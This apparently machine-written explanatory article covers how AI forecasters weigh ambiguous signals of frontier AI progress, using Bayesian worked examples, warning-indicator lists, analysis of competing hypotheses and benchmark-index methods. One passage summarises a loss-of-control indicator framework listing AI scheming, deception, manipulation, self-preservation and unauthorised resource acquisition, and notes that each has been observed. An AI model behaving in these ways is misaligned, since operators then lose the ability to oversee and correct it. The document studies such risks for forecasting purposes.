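# How forecasters interpret ambiguous signals of frontier AI progress

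## What makes a signal ambiguous, and how far it should move a forecast

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate how capable AI systems will become, and when. Most forecasters work outside the few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, and they see little of the research itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the frontier company Anthropic, acknowledges that this makes the pace of progress hard for outsiders to judge. Outsiders rely instead on signals, which are observations from outside a company that may carry information about AI capability or how fast it is changing. Examples include a sudden rise in test scores, a large purchase of chips, and a change in hiring.

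Fairly few people interpret these signals professionally. Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, run their own tests on new models, while research institutes such as Epoch AI collect the published numbers and study the trends. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* describes a standing forecasting panel that asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) where AI will be in six months, a year and five years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), names two government bodies that do this work, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI companies also track their own models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's successive models predict unseen text, which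 is its main internal gauge of progress.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it possible to compare models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that FLOP counts depend on the precision of the numbers (64, 16 or 8 bits) and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two.

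In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the trend that earlier models had set. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put the model around seven months ahead of trend. At least three explanations fit a jump like that.

A score above trend might reflect a one-off boost. A company that makes one training run unusually large gets a better model now, but it can't keep enlarging its runs at that pace. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought a score above trend was unsurprising because Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models.

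A signal may be ambiguous because the measurement is faulty. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet tell whether the result reflected a real acceleration or a statistical artifact. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

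Or it might be a lasting speed-up, caused by a change in method or by AI tools doing more of the research.

These explanations imply quite different futures. Soon after the jump, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) would arrive in three to four years if existing trends simply continued, and could arrive in one to two if progress accelerated. How far should the jump move a forecaster from the longer estimate towards the shorter one?

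### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule. A forecaster's prior is the probability that he or she gives to an explanation before seeing the signal. The forecaster then asks, for each explanation, how probable the signal would be if that explanation were true. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio. For two rival explanations A and B, and a piece of evidence E, the general form of the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) amounts to this:

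P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B))

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The probability of A given E equals P(A) × P(E given A) / P(E). The same formula holds for B, so dividing one by the other cancels P(E). Nobody knows how probable a benchmark jump is overall, but because that term cancels, a forecaster only has to judge how much better one explanation predicts the jump than another.

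Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from one. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's 1999 manual for CIA analysts, illustrates this with fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because many illnesses cause fever.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster considers only the three explanations above and starts with probabilities of 0.5 for a one-off boost, 0.3 for a measurement fault and 0.2 for a lasting speed-up. Any of them would very probably produce a jump, so the forecaster gives the jump a probability of 0.8 under a boost, 0.8 under a fault and 0.9 under a speed-up. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40, 0.24 and 0.18, and dividing these by their total of 0.82 gives updated probabilities of 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22. With these likelihoods, even a spectacular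 jump hardly changes the forecaster's probabilities.

We can apply the same priors to a less striking observation, which is that the company's next model is also above trend. After a one-off boost, the next model should fall back towards the old line, so the likelihood of this observation is 0.15. A measurement fault would have to occur twice, so its likelihood is 0.10. A lasting speed-up makes the observation likely, at 0.70. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.075, 0.03 and 0.14. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.12 and 0.57, so the lasting speed-up moves from the least likely explanation to the most likely.

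| Illustrative numbers | One-off boost | Measurement fault | Lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the jump under this explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the explanation after the jump | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Probability that the next model is also above trend | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the explanation after that observation, from the same priors | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

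The likelihood ratio of speed-up to boost is 1.125 for the jump and about 4.7 for the next model. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, recommends taking logarithms of such ratios to gauge the strength of evidence, since logarithms add where ratios multiply. On that scale, the second observation is about thirteen times as strong as the first. Todd proposed a similar test at the time, which was to see whether the next one or two big releases would also land above trend. If the next model had instead landed on the old trend line, the probability of a lasting speed-up would have fallen to 0.08 with these numbers.

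A striking event can be weak evidence for choosing between explanations, partly because people usually think up the explanations afterward to fit the event, so they all predict it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and an event that all the competitors predict undermines none of them.

The jump can still be strong evidence on other questions. Suppose the forecaster had also considered a steady trend, in which progress continues as before, and had given it a probability of 0.8 before the jump. The other three explanations share the remaining 0.2 in the same proportions as before. A steady trend rarely produces a jump of this size, say with probability 0.05. After the jump, the probability of a steady trend falls from 0.80 to about 0.20, and that of a lasting speed-up rises from 0.04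 to about 0.18. That's a large change for anyone whose plans depend on a speed-up. The odds among the original three explanations are still exactly those from the first calculation. Arbital makes the same point with an example of three suspects, whose relative odds come out right however much probability is left for everyone else.

It is wise to leave some probability for explanations not on the forecaster's list, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an explanation that nobody wrote down. Sempere suspects that AI is a field in which the true explanation is likely to be missing from the list, and cites the rise of large language models, which observers in general failed to foresee.

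A measurement can also be strong evidence against a hypothesis but weak evidence for it. In the system card for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model, Anthropic uses the overall growth of capability this way. If AI tools were dramatically accelerating the company's research, capability would grow faster, so a lack of faster growth would nearly rule that out. But faster growth could also come from more staff, more compute or better human ideas, and Anthropic acknowledges that an upward bend in the trend "does not, on its own, tell us why".

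### Level, rate and date

People arguing about "progress" often confuse three quantities that a forecast may be about: the present level of capability, its rate of change, and the date of some milestone, such as the first AI system that can automate all AI research. A signal can be evidence about only one of these.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a milestone is 30 points above today's level on a capability scale and scores rise 15 points a year, so the milestone is two years away. Then a new model gains 8 points at once. If the gain is a measurement error, the milestone is still two years away. If it is a one-off boost and growth continues from the new level at the old pace, the remaining 22 points take about 18 months. But the boost may only bring future capabilities forward, as Todd suggests of an unusually large training run, in which case the level is higher today but the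 date may not move at all. If growth has doubled to 30 points a year, the remaining 22 points take about nine months.

Only the lasting speed-up reaches the milestone within a year. A forecaster with the worked example's priors would therefore put the chance of reaching it in that time at about 0.22 after the jump, and at about 0.57 after an above-trend follow-up.

Real forecasts are sensitive in the same way. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the Mythos jump, applies different rates of progress to a published model of AI timelines. In that model, AI that can automate all AI research arrives around February 2027 if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every month, and in August 2027 if it doubles every two months. The essay describes the one-month doubling as unlikely and the jump as probably an outlier.

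A forecaster needs more than one surprising model to learn how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the institute's combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Evidence of faster progress doesn't establish whether the latest model can do a particular job.

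Estimates of the rate of progress also depend on which dates are used. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of ordinary progress in two months, or three times the usual pace, but noted in a footnote that counting to the model's full release makes it three months. That lowers the estimate to twice the usual pace. Companies choose when to announce benchmark scores, as Mogensen and Stockton note, so a company may have had a capability well before it announced the score.

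Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which every extra point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Calling a leap big or progress exponential requires such a scale. If Lewis is right, the objection mostly undermines claims about rates. Whether one model can do a job that another can't is a question about level, which doesn't require that kind of scale.

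Other signals bear on the rate of progress but hardly at all on the current level of capability. For example, a contract for a new data centre is some evidence of how fast a company could progress in two years' time, but almost no evidence of how good its models are today.

Forecasts of dates are also uncertain because people define the milestone differently. One forecaster whom Sempere consulted knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines, and benchmark scores don't help predict how long that takes.

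### Why two forecasters can read one signal differently

People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines, according to Sarma and colleagues. Some of this disagreement presumably comes from error, but people who follow Bayes' rule can still honestly disagree by a wide margin.

Different priors are the simplest source of ambiguity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, was based on an 11-week investigation. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Many readers shortened their timelines considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz,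 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shortened his only a little because he had already made the major change.

Both reactions can be correct. Suppose a report is four times as probable if a large acceleration is under way as if it isn't. Someone who gave acceleration a probability of 0.2 goes to 0.5, and someone who began at 0.8 goes to 0.94. The first person moves about twice as far, although both apply the same likelihood ratio. Mowshowitz concludes that anyone who made a major update had been making a mistake beforehand, but that follows only if the earlier evidence already pointed clearly to acceleration. If it didn't, someone with reasonable doubts ought to make a large update when good evidence arrives.

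Forecasters may also disagree about the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree how probable a result is under each hypothesis, and any dispute about what the result means then comes from the priors. Nobody can do this for a benchmark jump, because there is no long record of AI companies from which to count how often a lasting speed-up produces a jump of a given size. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz that a larger model should beat the trend will give the jump a high probability under a one-off boost from extra compute. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that one outside guess at the training compute of Mythos Preview was roughly on the long-run trend. A reader who trusts that guess should give the jump a lower probability under that hypothesis.

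Access to confidential information does not always resolve ambiguity. METR's investigators saw confidential data and interviewed staff, but METR still wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from the public version "had multiple plausible interpretations".

### Signals that share a source

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals if the signals are independent under each explanation. This means that, assuming a given explanation is true, learning one signal doesn't change the probability of another. News about AI often violates this condition because charts, essays and other people's estimates reuse the same measurement.

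Several estimates can amount to one signal if they rest on the same data. In an essay, Todd asks whether to trust an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index or Anthropic's own version of the index, which put the model well ahead of trend. A reader replied that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's figures. Todd also infers from the model's score on Anthropic's index that it could complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump on that index by another route and got 87 hours, so all four figures come from the same data.

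Counting the same evidence twice can move a forecast much too far. In the worked example, a second model above trend raised the probability of a lasting speed-up from 0.20 to 0.57. If the forecaster reads about that model in two places and counts it twice, the probability rises to 0.87.

A shared source causes a different problem when the test itself is faulty. The example assumed that a fresh measurement fault would have to occur to put the next model above trend, and gave this only a 0.10 chance. But if the same flawed test scores both models, the flaw will probably inflate both scores. If the chance is 0.60 instead, the probabilities after the follow-up are 0.46 for a measurement fault, 0.35 for a lasting speed-up and 0.19 for a one-off boost, so a measurement fault becomes the most likely explanation. A follow-up is much more informative if it uses a different test, preferably one built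 by different people.

Agreement among separate methods deserves some weight. Expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this consistency strengthens the signal, though they warn that all the methods have significant limitations. The methods are also only partly independent. Survey respondents and market traders read many of the same announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

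## Warning indicators and tables of rival explanations: how the methods work

To interpret ambiguous signals, AI forecasters now borrow two tools from military intelligence analysts: lists of indicators and tables that compare rival explanations. An indicator is a signal that forecasters choose in advance to watch because its value should differ between explanations. In the earlier example with three explanations, the next model's score would be a good indicator, and the original jump would be a poor one.

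### Signals, noise and lists of indicators

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of relevant information. Codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships lay in each. But Tokyo was asking for shipping reports from other ports too, so the message could be read as routine espionage. Wohlstetter took the word "noise" from communications engineering to describe the irrelevant and contradictory material that surrounds important signals. Those signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand each of them fitted several explanations, most of which did not involve Hawaii.

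Cynthia Grabo, a career warning analyst for the US government, wrote a classified manual on the subject, which was published in abridged form in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. Grabo's analysts listed the steps that an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. They did this in quiet times so that they wouldn't have to decide what counted as a warning during a crisis. Grabo distinguished an indicator, which is a step the enemy might take, from an indication, which is evidence that the enemy is taking it. Such a list doesn't remove the ambiguity, because troops moving towards a border could be preparing for an exercise or an invasion, and Grabo insisted that piling up facts does not by itself produce a warning. The most useful items are steps that an army would take before an invasion but skip before an exercise.

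Some behaviour is also easier to fake than other behaviour. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that many statements and gestures are no harder for a deceiver to make than for an honest government. He called these "signals", using the word more narrowly than AI forecasters usually do. He used "indices" for behaviour that observers trust because it seems tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions.

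A chief executive who is trying to raise money might well announce that AI is transforming the company's research even if it isn't. If the probability of the announcement is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.75 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. A company that lets AI approve changes to its software will suffer if the AI does this badly, so this behaviour is closer to an index. Even an index can mislead, because the company may sincerely expect a speed-up that never happens.

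### Early indicators, late indicators and the cost of errors

A leading indicator changes before the development that forecasters care about, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They count benchmarks of research skill as leading indicators because AI systems acquire a capability before companies adopt it. Information about how companies use AI comes later. Changes in hiring could come very late, since a company might sideline its human researchers before changing whom it hires or fires.

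Early indicators are usually easier to dispute than late ones. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, discussed this in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025 for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She wants indicators that arrive in time to act on and that sceptics can't dismiss as unrealistic, but finds few that meet both conditions. Benchmarks arrive early, but they tend to overstate how well AI does real work. If a company saw its own researchers making discoveries faster than before, Cotra would call that "a very late but also very clear signal".

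Indicators can produce false alarms, when they point to a development that isn't occurring, or misses, when they fail to show one that is. Loosely worded milestones cause many false alarms. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog essay, gives the example of Racter, a simple special-purpose program that produced a book long before modern language models. Someone waiting for "the first book by an AI" would have raised the alarm, although Racter had none of the abilities that writing a book normally requires.

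Suppose a forecaster watches four indicators of a lasting speed-up. Each fires with probability 0.7 if a speed-up is under way and 0.2 if it isn't, independently of the others. The forecaster has to decide how many must fire before raising the alarm.

| Indicators needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if there is no speed-up | Chance of a miss if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 59% | 1% |
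| At least 2 | 18% | 8% |
| At least 3 | 3% | 35% |
| All 4 | 0.2% | 76% |

Every step down the table trades false alarms for misses. Only better indicators, with likelihood ratios further from one, can reduce both.

The right threshold depends on the prior and on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, the forecaster should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a speed-up exceeds F / (F + M). With a prior of 0.2, that probability is 0.04 if one of the four indicators fires, 0.30 if two fire and 0.80 if three fire. If the two errors are equally harmful, the probability has to exceed 0.5, so the forecaster should wait for three indicators. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability only has to exceed 0.09, so two indicators are enough. If a miss is fifty times as harmful, one is enough.

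People who worry about large and irreversible harms therefore tend to favour a low threshold. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, argue that spending slightly too much on monitoring false positives is better than missing a chance to prepare for a major change. This is reasonable when a false alarm only takes up some analysts' time, but less so when the alarm is public, because people stop listening. In June 1940 the army in Hawaii went on alert for a raid that never came, and Wohlstetter counted such alarms among the reasons officers discounted later warnings.

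### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An indicator list helps analysts to decide what to watch. Richards Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to help them judge what they have already seen. Heuer thought that most analysts pick the explanation that seems likeliest, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. They nearly always do find some, because most evidence fits several explanations. As *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets it out, the method has eight steps:

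1. List the hypotheses. A group with varied backgrounds should do this, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody should judge the ideas until they are all on the table.
2. List the evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that ought to have happened under some hypothesis but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.
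4. Revise the table. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and set aside evidence that doesn't discriminate between them.
5. Work down each column and try to refute the hypothesis at the top. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is provisionally the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
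8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Heuer's example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements fit every hypothesis, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad would be diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. This contrast between statements and broadcasts is close to Jervis's distinction. Heuer also suggests noting in the table how easily someone could fake or conceal each item.

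The table below applies the method to the three explanations from the earlier example, using invented evidence. Each number is the probability of an observation if the explanation is true. A minus marks an inconsistency, which here means a probability below 0.4.

| Evidence | One-off boost | Measurement fault | Lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model scores far above trend | + (0.80) | + (0.80) | + (0.90) |
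| Independent users see similar gains in their own work | + (0.80) | − (0.20) | + (0.80) |
| The model costs no more to run than the last one | − (0.30) | + (0.50) | + (0.60) |
| A rival's new model is above trend on a different test | − (0.30) | − (0.30) | + (0.60) |
| The first company's next model is back on the old trend | + (0.85) | + (0.90) | − (0.30) |
| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
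| Probability by Bayes' rule, equal priors | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Probability by Bayes' rule, priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

An analyst who counts inconsistencies will rank the lasting speed-up first. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the three explanations start out equally probable and the five observations are independent under each explanation. But the forecaster in the example began by thinking a one-off boost two and a half times as probable as a speed-up, and with those priors the boost is still more probable. Counting inconsistencies doesn't take these priors into account.

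The count also ignores how strongly an observation conflicts with an explanation. Suppose a lasting speed-up gave the next model only a 0.05 chance of falling back to the old trend, instead of 0.30. The table would have the same pluses and minuses, but with equal priors, the probability of a speed-up would fall from 0.52 to 0.16, and the one-off boost would become the most probable explanation, at 0.59.

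Counting minuses gives the same ranking as Bayes' rule if the explanations have equal priors and the evidence has only two possible strengths. Suppose every plus stands for the same high probability h and every minus for the same low probability l. An explanation's score is then its prior times h to the power of its number of pluses times l to the power of its number of minuses. Every column has the same number of rows, so with equal priors the explanation with the fewest minuses comes first. Counting an observation twice also distorts the table. If the last observation took up two rows, all three explanations would have two minuses.

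Heuer knew about some of these problems. In the chapter, he calls the count a rough ranking, uses a double minus for an especially damaging item, and tells analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the table. He also suggests replacing the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. This probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the table then lacks only the priors. An analyst can add some background knowledge as a row, such as "lasting speed-ups have been rare", but a simple count would give it no more weight than any other row.

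Simple marks are still useful because nobody can really defend a probability of 0.30 over 0.35 in the row for the cost of running a model, and a plus or a minus doesn't imply that precision. A sensible compromise is to fill in the marks first and then estimate probabilities for the two or three rows that decide the result.

ACH can also help analysts interpret missing evidence. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* argues that the analysts had treated an unproven hypothesis as if it were disproved. If they had listed "India is preparing a test and hiding the preparations" as a hypothesis, they would have had to ask whether they could expect to see evidence of it.

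The same applies to an AI company that might be secretly accelerating. If the prior probability of this is 0.20 and a secret acceleration has a 0.2 chance of leaving a public trace, finding no trace lowers the probability only to 0.17. If the chance of a trace were 0.9, finding none would lower it to about 0.02. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra published in Asterisk, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he expects an early warning before AI becomes dangerous. But he concedes that if none comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement. Anyone reassured by a lack of warning signs therefore has to show that somebody was measuring.

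### Listing, ranking, giving probabilities and predicting

The phrase "considering alternative explanations", often used to describe ACH and similar methods, covers four different practices. A forecaster can do any one of them badly and the others well.

Listing the explanations protects against overlooking one, but it doesn't commit forecasters to a view about which is right, so two people with identical lists can still expect opposite outcomes.

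Ranking the explanations doesn't show how much more probable one is than another. In the worked table, applying Bayes' rule to the original priors gives probabilities of 0.53 for the boost, 0.33 for the speed-up and 0.14 for the measurement fault. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 would give the same ranking. If missing a speed-up would do great harm, a policymaker should prepare for one at 0.33 but might reasonably decide not to at 0.06.

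Numerical probabilities are more precise than words. Heuer points out that analysts who call something "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance. Numbers also let others check a forecaster's record. In forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance to the near-full automation of AI research and a 5% chance to AI that outperforms top human experts.

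A further step is to write down in advance what each explanation predicts, because a forecaster may have precise probabilities for the explanations without having decided what would change them. Heuer includes this as the last step of ACH, partly because it makes a surprise harder to explain away. For example, according to a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's software engineering forecasts from 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative by the following month. Without a written forecast, Cotra could easily have remembered expecting something closer to what happened.

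Predictions are most useful when they include likelihoods as well as outcomes. For example, a forecaster might say that the next model has a 0.7 probability of landing above trend if progress is speeding up, but only 0.15 if there was a one-off boost. Readers can then work out how much to change their views when they see the result.

### Indicator lists for AI

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow the military method most directly. Their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which covers AI systems whose actions their operators can no longer prevent or reverse. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the competent pursuit of unintended goals, and a gradual drift in behaviour. Like Grabo, they distinguish indicators from indications, which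 are documented cases.

All seven have already appeared somewhere, so a checklist would now have every item ticked. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore add warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, at level 3 several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The levels can separate behaviour seen only in research from a problem in deployed systems. They are less able to separate worsening behaviour from wider use or closer scrutiny, which would also produce more incidents, and they bear only indirectly on how fast capability is growing. A bipartisan US bill of September 2025 addressed the same risk, naming loss of control as an incident that the Department of Energy might have to evaluate.

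Cremer and Whittlestone look for bottlenecks in research. They would ask experts which capabilities AI lacks, have them draw arrows from each capability to the ones that depend on it, and then pick out the capabilities with many outgoing arrows or with no way around them. These are the "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. As an illustration, the two authors drew a map themselves from interviews with 25 experts about what separates AI from roughly average human ability at economically useful tasks. It gave them three candidates:

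- representations that let a system put different contents into the same abstract slot, as algebra does with *x*;
- flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and to revise what it had learned;
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as numbers or intentions.

Canaries could help to separate a lasting speed-up from a one-off boost. If a model that beats the trend has also acquired flexible memory, more gains should follow in everything that depends on memory, whereas the gain may stop there if the model hasn't removed any bottleneck. But none of the three candidates comes with a test for whether a system has it, which leaves them open to the Racter problem. The warning might also be short, as Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge, because passing one bottleneck could very quickly lead to the next advances.

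In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Steve Newman (2025), who also co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*, starts instead from a slow scenario and a fast one and looks for observations that would differ between them. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must be able to replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI has had no earth-shaking impact by 2035. In the fast one, AGI could arrive around the end of 2028, or a little sooner with a good deal of luck.

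*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists publicly observable signs of the fast scenario. Reasoning models would improve at tasks without clear right answers as well as at mathematics and code. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, would work for hours and resist attempts to trick them. Companies would release a larger model that was better on many fronts at once, spending on data centres would keep growing geometrically, and at least one breakthrough as important as reasoning models would occur each year. If the fast scenario was right, Newman expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

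Some of these indicators separate the two scenarios much better than others. In the slow scenario, training methods work only where answers are easy to check, so broad progress on messier tasks would be strong evidence against it. An impressive larger model would be weaker evidence, since Newman's slow scenario also includes a generation of larger models, though with a smaller gain. It also wouldn't show whether the speed-up was lasting or a one-off boost. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 seems to meet the requirement for work lasting several hours, but the estimate is based on software tasks, the area where AI is strongest in both scenarios.

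Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was accelerating AI research, and doubted that outsiders could see this. Even if they could, they might disagree about what it meant for the date of AGI. One commenter on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* asked whether Newman would change the forecast if AI made a company's researchers ten times as productive. Another replied that the real constraints were computing power and good judgment about which ideas to try, so AI engineers might double the effective research labour but would not multiply it by ten.

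Toner and colleagues found this kind of disagreement throughout their workshop, and describe four models of how the automation of AI research might go:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process.
- **Fizzle.** AI also does a growing share of the research, but the discoveries become too hard to find, and capability levels off.
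- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some tasks and not others, and the remaining tasks limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Automation keeps creating a need for new kinds of human work, so people stay central even if progress is fast.

Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, if AI makes a fraction p of research work s times faster, research as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the factor could not exceed 5.

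The share of research that AI performs rises in both an explosion and a fizzle, so it is a poor indicator for telling them apart. A measure of results would be better. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of prediction error. If AI does a growing share of the research but that requirement falls no faster than before, the evidence favours a fizzle or Amdahl's law. A sign of an expanding pie would be that researchers keep taking on new tasks that AI can't yet do.

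The workshop participants still doubted that new data would settle the matter soon, because both the people who expect rapid progress and the people who expect a plateau can explain evidence that seems to contradict their view. Suppose AI is bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects a plateau sees a limit on general intelligence, while someone who expects rapid progress blames the software tools and predicts quick improvement. The observation is fairly probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio stays near one. The prediction that the weakness will disappear once the tools improve has no deadline, so forecasters could make the observation more informative by writing down how long the weakness would last under each theory.

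Most of Cotra's proposals aim to get better data from the companies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra asks them to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product. Forecasters could then distinguish real acceleration from a change in the timing of announcements, and could see a growing gap between internal and public models. The scores would not identify the cause of an acceleration, so Cotra also wants randomised trials in which some teams get a new AI tool earlier than others. A difference between the teams couldn't come from extra chips or from a general improvement in human ideas. METR's trial in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while Mogensen and Stockton describe a later trial that suggested a speedup but had methodological problems.

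Cotra also wants to know what fraction of a company's software changes are both written and reviewed by AI. Executives often announce how much of their code AI writes, but people may still review all of it, which would limit the pace of development, as in Amdahl's law. When AI also does the reviewing, that limit starts to disappear, and the company shows that it trusts AI with important work. Cotra would track the same trend in management decisions.

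Companies have good reasons to keep the most informative numbers private. Reporting a very high rate of discovery encourages competitors to find out how the company achieved it, and a low rate may alarm investors. Benchmark scores are much less sensitive, which helps explain why outsiders have so many of them.

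## Benchmark jumps: what can make scores rise suddenly

Most claims that AI is accelerating start from a benchmark jump, because outsiders have so many benchmark scores. Forecasters mostly judge these jumps with two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both are statistical estimates, so a jump can come from the estimation method as well as from the model.

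### How ECI joins many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score close to zero on it and strong models all score close to 100%, so it can't separate the models within either group. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind ECI, which joins many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

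score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 4. An old model scores 12% on the easier one, which puts it 0.5 units below that benchmark's difficulty. A middling model scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, so it is 0.5 units above the first and 0.5 below the second, and the two benchmarks are one unit apart. If a new model then scores 50% on the harder benchmark, it is 1.5 units above the old model, even though the two models have not been tested on the same benchmark.

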